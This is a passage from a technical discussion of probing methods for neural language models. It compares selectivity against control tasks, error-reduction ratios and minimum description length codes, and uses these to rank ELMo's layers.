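Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes. The most successful for tagging was to force the vector through a bottleneck. In an MLP, this means a small hidden layer. In a linear probe, it means replacing the weight matrix A with a product LR, where R reduces the 1,024 coordinates to a few numbers and L turns those into scores for the 45 tags. If R produces ten numbers, the linear probe has 10,690 weights instead of 46,080. Its accuracy fell by 7.2 points on the control task but by only 0.2 on the real one.

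The MLP's accuracy fell by 12.2 points on the control task and 0.1 points on the real task. The paper gives the size of this probe's hidden layer as 10 units in one place and 45 in another, both far below 1,000. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units have many more parameters than they need.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also worked, especially for dependency edges. With a decay constant of 0.1, the MLP's selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2, while its accuracy on the real task fell by 1.8 points. However, only some constants work, and experimenters have no obvious way to find them without running a control task.

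Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for tagging. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to 4,000 sentences and then to 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. Part of the gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the ceiling on control accuracy for any probe. If 20 percent of test tokens belong to types missing from the smaller set, the ceiling in the earlier example falls from 95.6 to 82.4 percent. For dependency edges, the smaller sets also greatly reduced accuracy on the real task.

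Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it didn't reliably make MLPs more selective. On tagging, it slightly raised the MLP's accuracy on both the real and the random tags. One likely reason is that dropout is meant to narrow the gap between training and test performance, and memorising words creates little of that gap because the test sentences reuse the same words. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, which reached a selectivity of 16.7, more than twice that of the hand-picked setting. Early stopping after a fixed number of steps made little difference to tagging but made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

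Later work on a different model supports some of this advice. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) tried more than 10,000 settings for MLP probes on multilingual BERT, with English, French and Spanish text. Smaller probes were generally better by the selectivity criterion, and a little weight decay helped. Stopping before about 24,000 training steps could make the probes worse.

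### The plural company names

To see whether selective probes also make different mistakes, Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on the real tags and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where "rental" is an adjective in the treebank. The linear probes were better at singular proper nouns, which the MLPs often labelled as plural when they ended in -s, as in "Environmental Systems Co." and "Dataproducts".

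Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the vector contains separate signs that a word is a proper noun and that it looks plural, and that the MLP combines them into a category that ELMo itself may not represent. The errors are consistent with this hypothesis but don't establish it. A linear probe can also combine the two signs, by adding a term for "proper" and a term for "plural" to each noun tag's score.

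Pimentel and colleagues, who argued in 2020 for using the strongest probe available, conclude the opposite. They expect the more selective probe to mislead more often because the MLP is more accurate overall. But the MLP leads by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to show which probe reflects ELMo more accurately. The source of the errors also matters more here than their number. If the MLP combines two unrelated signs into a category of its own, the resulting errors come from the probe rather than from ELMo.

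### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity itself. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. "But why should we punish memorization?" they ask, since learning a language involves memorising many words. They add that control tasks don't resemble language, because they remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control task.

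The complaint about ambiguity is fair, but a different control could address it. One could shuffle the real tags among the tokens of each word type, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with positions. "Love" would still be a noun exactly as often as before, and only the connection between tag and context would be lost.

It matters whether the network or the probe did the memorising. If a language model learned in training that "city" is a noun, a probe should detect that. But the probe can also learn it from the treebank's labels, in which case the knowledge comes from the people who annotated the text. Hewitt's blog post gives the example of a camera, which nobody would say has learned to classify images just because someone can train a classifier on its photographs. A control task isolates the probe's contribution, because the network could not have learned the random labels.

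Zhu and Rudzicz express the same distinction mathematically. A probe's average loss is

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. The loss can be low because the representation is informative, which makes I(Y; R) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes KL(p ‖ q) small. Pimentel and colleagues had called this a false dichotomy. The equation shows that the two causes are distinct, but it doesn't show that a small KL term is a bad thing. For anyone who wants to estimate mutual information, it is exactly what a good probe should have. The objection therefore succeeds if probing is meant to measure mutual information, and fails if it is meant to show what the network has made easy to extract.

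Pimentel and colleagues' control keeps the real labels and replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word type. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that this control and Hewitt and Liang's have nearly the same error when used to estimate information, and that they agree in practice about which probes are good. The evidence for practical agreement is weak, since the rank correlation between the two criteria across the three languages was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Within a single criterion, the correlation between rankings by accuracy and by loss was about as low, so the rankings seem to have been unstable in general. Hewitt and colleagues later gave the probe the word's identity along with the layer's vector, so that how easily the layer reveals the word no longer matters.

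### Ability to memorise and actual memorising

Neither side of this dispute removes one limitation of selectivity. Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to succeed, but on the real task the probe may find a general pattern and have little need to memorise.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* estimates how much a probe memorises when it is trained on the real labels. It splits the training sentences into two random halves and trains a part-of-speech probe on one half. It then compares the probe's test accuracy on words that occur only in the half used for training with its accuracy on words that occur only in the other half. The two groups contain similar, mostly uncommon words, so higher accuracy on the words seen in training indicates memorising.

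The network was a transformer trained to translate Czech into English. With 30,000 training sentences and vectors that depend on context, the familiar words had an advantage of 1.6 points with an MLP and none with a linear probe. With only 50 sentences, the advantage was 4.4 points with the MLP and 3.3 with the linear probe. It was much larger with context-free word vectors, up to 24 points with 50 sentences. These results suggest that memorising words may add only a point or two to an MLP's accuracy on the real task, even when its control accuracy is very high. But they come from one translation model, and the method can't test very common words, because those appear in both halves.

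Control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a tagging control on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe's control accuracy was 69.6 percent on the trained model and 45.7 percent on the random one, while a linear probe's was 48.8 percent and 35.8 percent. The random labels were unrelated to GPT-2's training, so the difference between the two models must come from how easily each probe could recognise words from the vectors.

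Li and colleagues also tested a method that has GPT-2 predict the tag, guided by a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet on the random copy it tagged only 13.1 percent of words correctly, barely more than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9 percent. A method can therefore look unselective because the network makes words easy to recognise, even if the method learns little on its own. Control accuracy can also differ between two layers with the same kind of probe because words are easier to identify from one layer than from the other, as Hewitt and Liang found when they compared ELMo's two contextual layers.

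## How subtracting control accuracy reorders the layers

Since words are easier to identify from some layers than from others, switching from accuracy to selectivity can change which layer comes out ahead. If A is a probe's accuracy on the real task and C is its control accuracy, then selectivity is S = A − C, and between any two layers

ΔS = ΔA − ΔC

A layer can have lower accuracy than its neighbour but higher selectivity if its control accuracy is lower by a larger amount. If control accuracy is the same at every layer, the selectivity curve is the accuracy curve shifted down, with every peak and boundary at the same layer.

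Subtracting control accuracy barely changes the shape of a layer-by-layer curve when no probe can learn the control. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probes four transformers that process measurements over time instead of text. Its control uses random labels that aren't tied to word types, and control accuracy stays near chance at every layer. In one of the models, selectivity on three of the tasks rises by an average of 26.7 points through the first layer. Across all four models, the average changes in selectivity and in raw accuracy never differ by more than 0.05 points. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences. On a task with two equally likely answers, its average control accuracy stays between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, with no pattern across layers.

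### The two contextual layers of ELMo

Subtracting accuracy on a control task that gives each word type one fixed random label can reorder layers, because a probe can learn those labels. Hewitt and Liang showed this with ELMo's two contextual layers (layers 1 and 2). They also probed an untrained encoder, a recurrent network with random weights that takes ELMo's trained word layer as input. This encoder mixes in information from neighbouring words but has learned nothing about how words behave in context.

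Each cell shows real accuracy minus control accuracy, which equals selectivity. All the probes have the default settings.

| Task and probe | Untrained encoder | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 96.3 − 75.7 = 20.6 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4 |
| Tagging, MLP | 97.1 − 95.5 = 1.6 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.0 − 88.2 = 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 79.9 − 84.2 = −4.3 | 89.7 − 83.0 = 6.7 | 84.5 − 78.3 = 6.2 |
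| Dependency edges, MLP | 86.5 − 95.5 = −9.0 | 92.5 − 93.5 = −1.0 | 89.5 − 88.1 = 1.4 |

From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's tagging accuracy falls by 0.6 points and its control accuracy falls by 6.0, so selectivity rises by 5.4. Layer 2 ranks above layer 1 on selectivity only because its control accuracy is lower.

The paper states that layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 with every probe, but its numbers show an exception. With the bilinear probe for dependency edges, accuracy falls by 5.2 points from layer 1 to layer 2 and control accuracy by only 4.7, so layer 1 remains more selective, 6.7 to 6.2. That 0.5-point lead is too small to mean much, because the paper reports two accuracies for the same probe on the same layer, 89.7 and 89.0, which differ by more than that.

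The probe's settings can also affect selectivity more than the choice of layer does. Adding a bottleneck to the linear probe on layer 1 raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0, above the default probe's 31.4 on layer 2. Comparing layers by selectivity therefore requires using the same settings on every layer, and even then the result might change with different settings. Hewitt and Liang compared the layers only at the default settings.

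Judged by accuracy, layer 2 looks hardly better than the untrained encoder. It leads by 0.3 points with the linear probe and trails by 0.1 with the MLP, so one might conclude that it has learned nothing about parts of speech. Its selectivity, however, is higher by 10.8 points with the linear probe and by 7.2 with the MLP. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained encoder rely on recognising words. Words are harder to recognise from layer 2, so a probe that does equally well there must be using something that ELMo learned. (Pimentel and colleagues, who dispute this reading, describe the baseline as ELMo's word layer, but it is the word layer passed through an untrained network.)

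### Word identity fades with depth

Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from layer 1 because that layer is closer to the word layer. The same should be true of transformers, where every layer adds other information to the word's embedding.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. For each layer, they trained a map from a token's vector back to its input embedding, then checked whether the closest embedding in the same passage belonged to the right token. Token identity was largely recoverable, but gradually became harder to recover in deeper layers. This test is more forgiving than a control task because the right token only had to be the closest match within its passage, which averaged 58 tokens, rather than within the whole vocabulary. Li and Subramani similarly find that linear probes of newer language models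 identify a word's lexeme, or dictionary entry, most easily in the early layers.

The pattern also depends on what a network learns to predict. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same data to predict the next word, to fill in masked words as BERT does, or to translate. At each layer, they sorted the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent words and word fragments into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about its word. This information declined steadily with depth in the next-word model and less sharply in the translation model. In the masked model, it declined at first but recovered in the top two layers, where the model prepares to output the word at that position.

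Clustering ignores small differences between vectors, so these estimates reflect how prominent a word's identity is, and the exact mutual information needn't fall. A probe with limited capacity and data also depends on prominence, so control accuracy should follow a similar pattern. In a next-word model, it should fall with depth, which raises selectivity in the later layers relative to the earlier ones. In a masked model, it should recover near the top, which would lower selectivity there.

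*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* finds a curve of this shape in seven masked models. Selectivity for part-of-speech tagging is low in the early layers, climbs through the middle, levels off in the deeper layers and dips slightly at the end. The paper takes this to show where the models encode syntax. That may be right, but selectivity could also climb and then dip because word identity fades and then returns, even if tagging accuracy were the same at every layer.

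### What control accuracy measures

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Li and colleagues found that it fell when all of GPT-2's weights, including its embeddings, were randomised. But the linear probe's control accuracy is higher on ELMo's untrained encoder (75.7 percent) than on either trained layer. A likely reason is that the untrained encoder still receives ELMo's trained word vectors. Removing training can therefore make words easier or harder to recognise, depending on which parts of the network are left untrained.

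Selectivity thus means different things in different comparisons. When several probes are trained on the same layer's vectors, differences in control accuracy come from the probes, but when the same kind of probe is trained on several layers, they come from how easily it can identify the word from each layer's vectors. Some experiments vary both the probe and the layers. In Li and colleagues' study, the linear probe used only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP used a learned mixture of all twelve, so the earlier layers may partly explain the MLP's higher control accuracy.

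### Correction or new bias?

Adjusting for word identity makes sense because words are easier to recognise from ELMo's layer 1, so more of a probe's accuracy there may come from memorising.

The trouble is that selectivity subtracts the whole of control accuracy, as though each point lost on the random labels cost a point on the real ones. Suppose that it costs k points instead. The change in accuracy that has nothing to do with memorising is then

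ΔA − kΔC

Suppose each layer's score is its task accuracy minus k times its control accuracy, so that k is 0 for plain accuracy and 1 for selectivity. The two layers tie when k = ΔA / ΔC, where ΔA is the difference between their task accuracies and ΔC is the difference between their control accuracies. Layer 2 scores higher when k is above that value.

| Task and probe | Change in accuracy, layer 1 to 2 | Change in control accuracy | Value of k at which the layers tie |
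|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | −0.6 | −6.0 | 0.10 |
| Tagging, MLP | −0.3 | −4.6 | 0.07 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | −5.2 | −4.7 | 1.11 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | −3.0 | −5.4 | 0.56 |

For tagging, layer 2 ranks higher even if only a tenth of the loss in control accuracy carries over to the real task. For dependency edges with an MLP, more than half would have to carry over, which is hard to believe because memorising words helps little in finding their parents. The reversal for tagging is therefore more credible than the one for dependency edges.

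Even for tagging, k could be below a tenth. In the Czech-to-English translation model discussed earlier, memorising words added little to a probe's accuracy on the real tags when there was plenty of training data. ELMo may be different, but Hewitt and Liang's experiment doesn't measure k.

Subtracting control accuracy also penalises a layer for keeping words recognisable, and it is debatable whether it should. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorising, and the objection is at least as strong when the penalty falls on a layer. Like the probe, later parts of the network are trained, and they may have stored facts about particular words in their weights. A layer that preserves word identity clearly could let them use those facts.

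Subtracting control accuracy can greatly affect claims about stages. If tagging accuracy is 97 percent at all twelve layers of a network while control accuracy falls steadily from 90 to 60 percent, selectivity rises from 7 to 37 points. A reader who saw only the selectivity curve might conclude that the network works out parts of speech gradually, even though the only thing that changed was how easily the probe could recognise words.

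Selectivity helps test whether a probe could have got its score by memorising words. But as a measure of how much grammar each layer contains, it is biased towards layers where the word's identity is hardest to recover. Plotting accuracy and control accuracy as separate curves is safer. If a boundary appears in their difference but not in the accuracy curve, the boundary comes from the control accuracy.

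### A control that measures overfitting

With a different control, the bias can be towards earlier layers. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of individual words, such as how concrete a word is, how pleasant its meaning is and how often people use it. Five of the models were encoders, which read text in both directions as BERT does, and five were decoders, which read from left to right and have up to 32 billion parameters.

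The properties are numbers, so the probes were regressions. Tikhomirova and Wulff used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and trained it on random sets of 4,000 words. They measured its success by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that does exactly as well as guessing the mean has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

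In the control, each property's values were shuffled among the words and the regression was trained again. This resembles a control task, since each word gets an arbitrary value, but memorising those values doesn't help here because each word has a single vector and the regression is always tested on words that were not in its training data. The best it can do is ignore the vectors and predict the mean.

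In practice it did worse, with R² from −0.58 to −0.01. The regression fits chance patterns in the shuffled training values, which adds random scatter to its predictions for new words. If the scatter has variance v and the property has variance σ², R² is about −v/σ², so a value of −0.58 means the scatter has about 58 percent as much variance as the property. This control therefore measures overfitting, which varies by layer because it depends on how many directions the vectors vary in and how large the vectors are relative to the penalty.

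Subtracting a negative control R² increases the score, and the increase is largest for the layers where the regression overfits most. Some increase is reasonable, because overfitting also lowers the raw R², but this one is probably too large. Suppose a layer really explains half of a property's variance, and overfitting lowers R² from 0 to −0.4 on the shuffled values. With the real values, only half of the variance is left to overfit, so overfitting lowers R² by roughly 0.2, from 0.5 to about 0.3. Selectivity is then 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7, well above the true value of 0.5.

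In encoders, ranking layers by raw R² puts the best layer in the last fifth of the model for 29.66 percent of model-property pairs. Ranking them by selectivity lowers that share to 7.41 percent. If the best layers were spread evenly, the share would be about 20 percent. In decoders, the share is below 1 percent on both scores, at 0.52 percent by raw R² and 0.86 percent by selectivity.

Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that layers near the output are a poor place to read these properties. The evidence is solid for decoders, but much of the evidence for encoders comes from the control. On average, the late encoder layers trail the best layer by about 0.027 in raw R² and 0.054 in selectivity. At least half of the selectivity gap must therefore come from the control, because the regression overfits the shuffled values less in the late layers than in the layers with the highest selectivity.

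The order in which the properties peak should be less sensitive to this problem, because on a given layer the regression should overfit the shuffled values of any property by a similar amount. Frequency tends to peak in earlier layers than concreteness or emotional tone, and this order is broadly the same across models. The curves also depended on how a word's vector was obtained. Words presented alone gave later and more pronounced peaks, while words presented in sentences gave flatter curves that stayed at 80 to 90 percent of their maximum selectivity through much of the network.

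### Where control tasks fit badly

The difficulty that Belinkov notes with control tasks for whole sentences can distort comparisons between tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, for example, plots selectivity for part-of-speech tagging. For named entities, such as people and places, it instead subtracts the score of the same model with random weights, layer by layer, because a name can span several words and it isn't obvious how to assign random labels to such spans. For the topics of news articles, it plots raw accuracy next to the score of a single untrained network.

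The paper concludes that knowledge about words is concentrated in the middle and later layers, while information about whole texts is spread across all layers. But control accuracy, which varies by layer, was subtracted from only the two word-level curves, so the subtraction could explain part of their contrast with the topic curve. Raw scores for all three tasks would allow a fairer comparison of the curves' shapes.

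Selectivity is also hard to compare between languages. One of the models, AfriBERTa, was never trained on isiXhosa, yet its best layer has a selectivity of 30.9 points in that language, compared with at most 18.9 in any of the other five. This is probably because isiXhosa often expresses in one word what English expresses in several. Many words in the test set would then be missing from the training set, which limits control accuracy. This limit affects the height of a selectivity curve, but it is the same for every layer.

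When the training and test sets share no words, as with the letter-counting probes in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, control accuracy would be close to chance at every layer, and subtracting it would leave the ranking of the layers unchanged. Those probes were more than 80 percent accurate at most layers when applied to the last token of the word. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, and memorising words can't explain the difference.

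Controls for shortcuts other than word identity can also bias a comparison of layers. In one control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all vectors at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label. A probe's score on those labels would depend on how clearly each layer encodes position.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

One alternative to a plain difference is to compare errors as a ratio. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from a language model's vector for its name. An average error in kilometres is hard to interpret on its own, so they divided it by the error of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates:

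error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

The score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the control. Liétard and colleagues used it for regression and kept selectivity for classification, but the formula works for both.

For the linear tagging probe on ELMo, error reduction (one minus the ratio of real-task error to control-task error) is 0.90 on both layers. The real-task error is 2.8 percent on layer 1 and 3.4 percent on layer 2, and the control-task error is 28.8 and 34.8 percent, so both errors are about a fifth higher on layer 2. With the MLP, layer 2 is still ahead, at 0.75 to layer 1's 0.63. With the bilinear probe for dependency edges, layer 1 is clearly ahead, at 0.39 to 0.29, although the two layers were almost level on selectivity.

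Using a ratio instead of a difference assumes that weaker recognition of words raises the two errors by the same factor. There is no more evidence for that than for the point-for-point trade-off that selectivity assumes. The ratio can also become extreme when the control error is small. For the MLP on the untrained encoder, the error is 13.5 percent on dependency edges and 4.5 percent on the control task, which gives an error reduction of −2. For the linear tagging probe, accuracy favours layer 1, selectivity favours layer 2, and error reduction doesn't distinguish between the two. Description length, which measures the effort needed to learn the real labels, ranks layer 1 first.

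## Measuring layers by description length

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two layers but need far more examples, or a much bigger network, on one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A lower number is better.

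### What Alice has to send

Alice has a layer's vectors and the part-of-speech tag of every token. Bob has the same vectors but no tags, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If she ignores the vectors, she can use the uniform code, which numbers the 45 possible tags and takes log₂ 45, or about 5.49, bits per token.

With a probe she can do better, by giving short codewords to the tags that the probe considers likely. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of p, the best code spends −log₂ p bits on it. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. For n tokens the total is

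L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a token's vector and yᵢ its tag. This is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary probe training already minimises. (A single codeword can't be a fraction of a bit long, but a code for the whole sequence can come within one bit of this total.)

But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe and can't train it without the tags, so the description length has to account for the probe too. Voita and Titov's main probe is an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has about 2.07 million weights when it reads ELMo's vectors. Sending these at 32 bits per weight would take 66 million bits, while the uniform code for all 950,028 tags in the training data takes only 5.2 million. Voita and Titov therefore borrow two shorter codes from Blier and Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), which used them to measure how well image classifiers compress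 their training labels.

### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the probe at all. She and Bob agree beforehand on its form, its random starting weights and the training procedure. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure from the same starting weights, so they end up with identical probes.
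3. Alice encodes the next block with this probe, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
4. They train again on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

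Suppose there are 100 labels of four kinds. The uniform code uses 2 bits per label, or 200 bits in all. Alice sends the labels in blocks of 10, 20 and 70. The probe learns faster on layer A than on layer B.

| Block | Labels the probe has trained on | Cost on layer A | Cost on layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 labels | 0 | 10 × 2 = 20 bits | 10 × 2 = 20 bits |
| Next 20 labels | 10 | 20 × 1 = 20 bits | 20 × 1.75 = 35 bits |
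| Last 70 labels | 30 | 70 × 0.5 = 35 bits | 70 × 0.8 = 56 bits |
| Total | | 75 bits | 111 bits |

A probe trained on all 100 labels might average 0.4 bits per label on either layer. The two layers would then have the same final loss, even though the online code is 36 bits shorter on layer A. Papers often report compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual codelength, which is 2.7 for layer A and 1.8 for layer B.

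Voita and Titov split the data into eleven blocks. The first ends at 0.1 percent of the data, and each later endpoint is about double the previous one, up to 100 percent. The first block of the treebank has 950 tags and takes about 5,200 bits to encode. The last block contains half of all the tags, and the probe that encodes it has trained on the other half.

This code has no separate part for the probe, but Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share by subtracting the final probe's loss on the full dataset from the total codelength. In the example, the final loss is 40 bits, which leaves 35 bits for the probe on layer A and 71 for the probe on layer B. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the online code contains the description of the trained network. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved a version of this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). They showed that if a network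 fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference between the total codelength and the final loss is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. A small probe on frozen vectors often fits less closely than that, so the split between probe and labels is only approximate, though this doesn't affect the total codelength.

### The variational code

With the variational code, Alice does send the weights, but only as precisely as the task requires. She and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution that describes the weights before anyone has seen a label. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for weights that don't. The codelength is

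L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the description length of the probe, measured by how far β has moved from the prior. The second is the average description length of the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β. Training minimises their sum.

For example, suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that keeps this distribution after training takes no bits to encode. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. Each extra decimal digit of precision therefore adds about 3.3 bits, and it shortens the total description only if it saves more than that on the labels.

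Voita and Titov use a different prior, from a compression method by Louizos and colleagues, that favors switching off entire units during training. The number of units left therefore also shows how large a probe each task needs.

### ELMo's layers in kilobits

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control. Each cell below shows the result for the real tags, then for the random tags.

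| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word layer) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The uniform code takes 950,028 × log₂ 45 bits, or about 5.2 million. The paper's compression ratios match these figures if a kbit is 1,024 bits. On layer 1, the variational code is about 60 times shorter than the uniform code and uses 0.09 bits per tag.

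Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags, followed by layer 2 and then layer 0. The gap between the two contextual layers is easier to see in code length than in accuracy. Layer 2's accuracy is 0.2 percentage points lower than layer 1's, but its variational code is 21 percent longer.

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags take far more bits to send. They need a minimum number of bits on any layer, because Bob can't guess the random tag of a word he hasn't met, so Alice must send a tag for each word type at least once. If the text had 40,000 word types and a random tag took 4 bits, these tags alone would take 156 kbits. Real tags can take fewer bits because words with similar vectors tend to have similar tags, so the probe can often predict the tag of a new word. This advantage doesn't show up in accuracy when there is enough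 training data for the probe to memorise nearly every word in the test set.

The pruned probes show a similar pattern. Each began with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the table shows how many inputs and units remained after pruning.

| ELMo layer | Probe for real tags | Probe for random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
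| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

On layer 1, the probe for the real tags keeps about 40,000 weights, slightly fewer than a linear probe has, while the probe for the random tags keeps about 307,000. Layer 0 has the smallest probe for the real tags, with about 17,000 weights, but the longest code. A bigger probe wouldn't help much there, because the embeddings don't depend on context, and Alice has to use bits to tell Bob whether each "play" is a noun or a verb.

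### Ten settings and five seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment using probes with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. Across these ten probes, the variational codelength for the real tags stays between 159 and 163 kbits on layer 0, between 82 and 85 on layer 1, and between 99 and 103 on layer 2. The online codelength varies a little more but always ranks the layers in the same order. Voita and Titov conclude that using description length removes the need to search for a good probe setting, as Hewitt and Liang had done by hand.

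The evidence is good for MLPs with at least 50 hidden units, but the result is less surprising than it looks. The pruned probes for the real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in their first hidden layer, so even the narrowest setting had roughly enough units. The random tags need more, and their codelengths depend on the setting. Their variational codes on layer 2 range from 611 to 875 kbits, and the narrowest probes have the longest codes. A real task that needed a large probe would presumably be just as sensitive to the setting.

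Accuracy ranks the contextual layers correctly in this test. Probes on layer 1 are more accurate than probes on layer 2 in all ten settings, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. But the comparison between tasks on layer 0 changes across settings, with the random tags giving the higher accuracy in eight and the real tags in two.

The stronger argument against accuracy is that its ranking of layers can change with the random seed, which sets a probe's starting weights. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 percent on layer 1 and 97.31 percent on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 and 97.48 percent. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds. An online code adds up losses over hundreds of thousands of predictions from ten trained probes, and it uses the predicted probabilities as well as the final choices, so random variation between training runs is more likely to average out.

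### An untrained ELMo

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word layer but had random weights above it. They used seven tasks, including tagging, labelling phrases and grammatical relations, and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). This experiment used a differently trained ELMo and different datasets, so its codelengths aren't comparable with those above.

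For tagging, the variational code takes 483 kbits on layer 0. In the trained network it takes 209 kbits on layer 1 and 252 on layer 2, and in the untrained one, 273 on both. The two untrained layers score almost identically on every task, with either code. Voita and Titov explain that a network's training objective makes its layers differ, and the untrained layers have had none. A flat curve from an untrained network is also a check that the method doesn't create differences between layers by itself.

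The same numbers weaken the case for a boundary between layers 0 and 1. Moving from layer 0 to layer 1 shortens the variational code by 274 kbits in the trained network and by 210 kbits in the untrained one, so about three quarters of the improvement requires no training above the word layer. With the online code, the share is 62 percent.

The two codes mostly agree. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks, which is true of the variational code, but the online code is slightly shorter on layer 2 for named entities (26 kbits against 27) and for relations between nouns (8.6 against 8.8). For coreference, the codes give opposite results on whether training helped layer 2. The variational code is longer on the trained layer than on the untrained one (56.8 kbits against 54.3), while the online code is shorter (55 against 65).

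### Why codelength and selectivity disagree

For tagging, ELMo's layer 1 ranks above layer 2 by codelength but below it by selectivity. The two measures disagree even in Voita and Titov's results for a single probe, where selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) is 5.6 points on layer 1 and 7.9 on layer 2.

Selectivity and codelength rank the two layers differently because selectivity takes the difference between the real and control tasks, not because the measure changes from accuracy to bits. Selectivity can also be computed in bits, by subtracting the codelength for the real tags from the codelength for the random ones. With the variational code, this difference is 385 kbits on layer 1 and 509 kbits on layer 2, so layer 2 is again more selective. Without the control task, accuracy and codelength are both better on layer 1 at the default setting.

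A layer gets a short code if a probe can learn the real tags from it with few examples or weights, by any method. One method is to recognise words and memorise their usual tags. Memorising takes examples or weights, so it lengthens the code, but it adds less on a layer where words are easy to recognise. The codes for the random tags show this difference, at 470 kbits on layer 1 and 612 kbits on layer 2. Selectivity penalises a layer for the same ease of recognition.

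Layer 1's lead of 18 kbits on the real tags could therefore come from a clearer encoding of grammar, from words that are easier to recognise, or from both. Random tags take 142 kbits more to encode from layer 2 than from layer 1. Nobody has measured how much of this difference carries over to the real tags, but about 13 percent would account for the entire lead. With the online code, about 9 percent would be enough.

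Codelength is a better guide than selectivity to which layer makes tagging easiest to learn, because how the probe does the tagging doesn't matter for that question. Neither measure settles which layer represents more grammar apart from the identity of the words.

### The probe, the prior and the training recipe

Description length accounts for a probe's complexity, but researchers still have to choose which probes Alice may use. In the earlier XOR network, a linear probe on layer 0 needs at least one bit per label, however many labels Alice sends. An MLP needs a fixed number of bits to learn the rule and almost none per label after that. With enough data, the MLP's codelength shows hardly any boundary between the layers, though the linear probe's still does.

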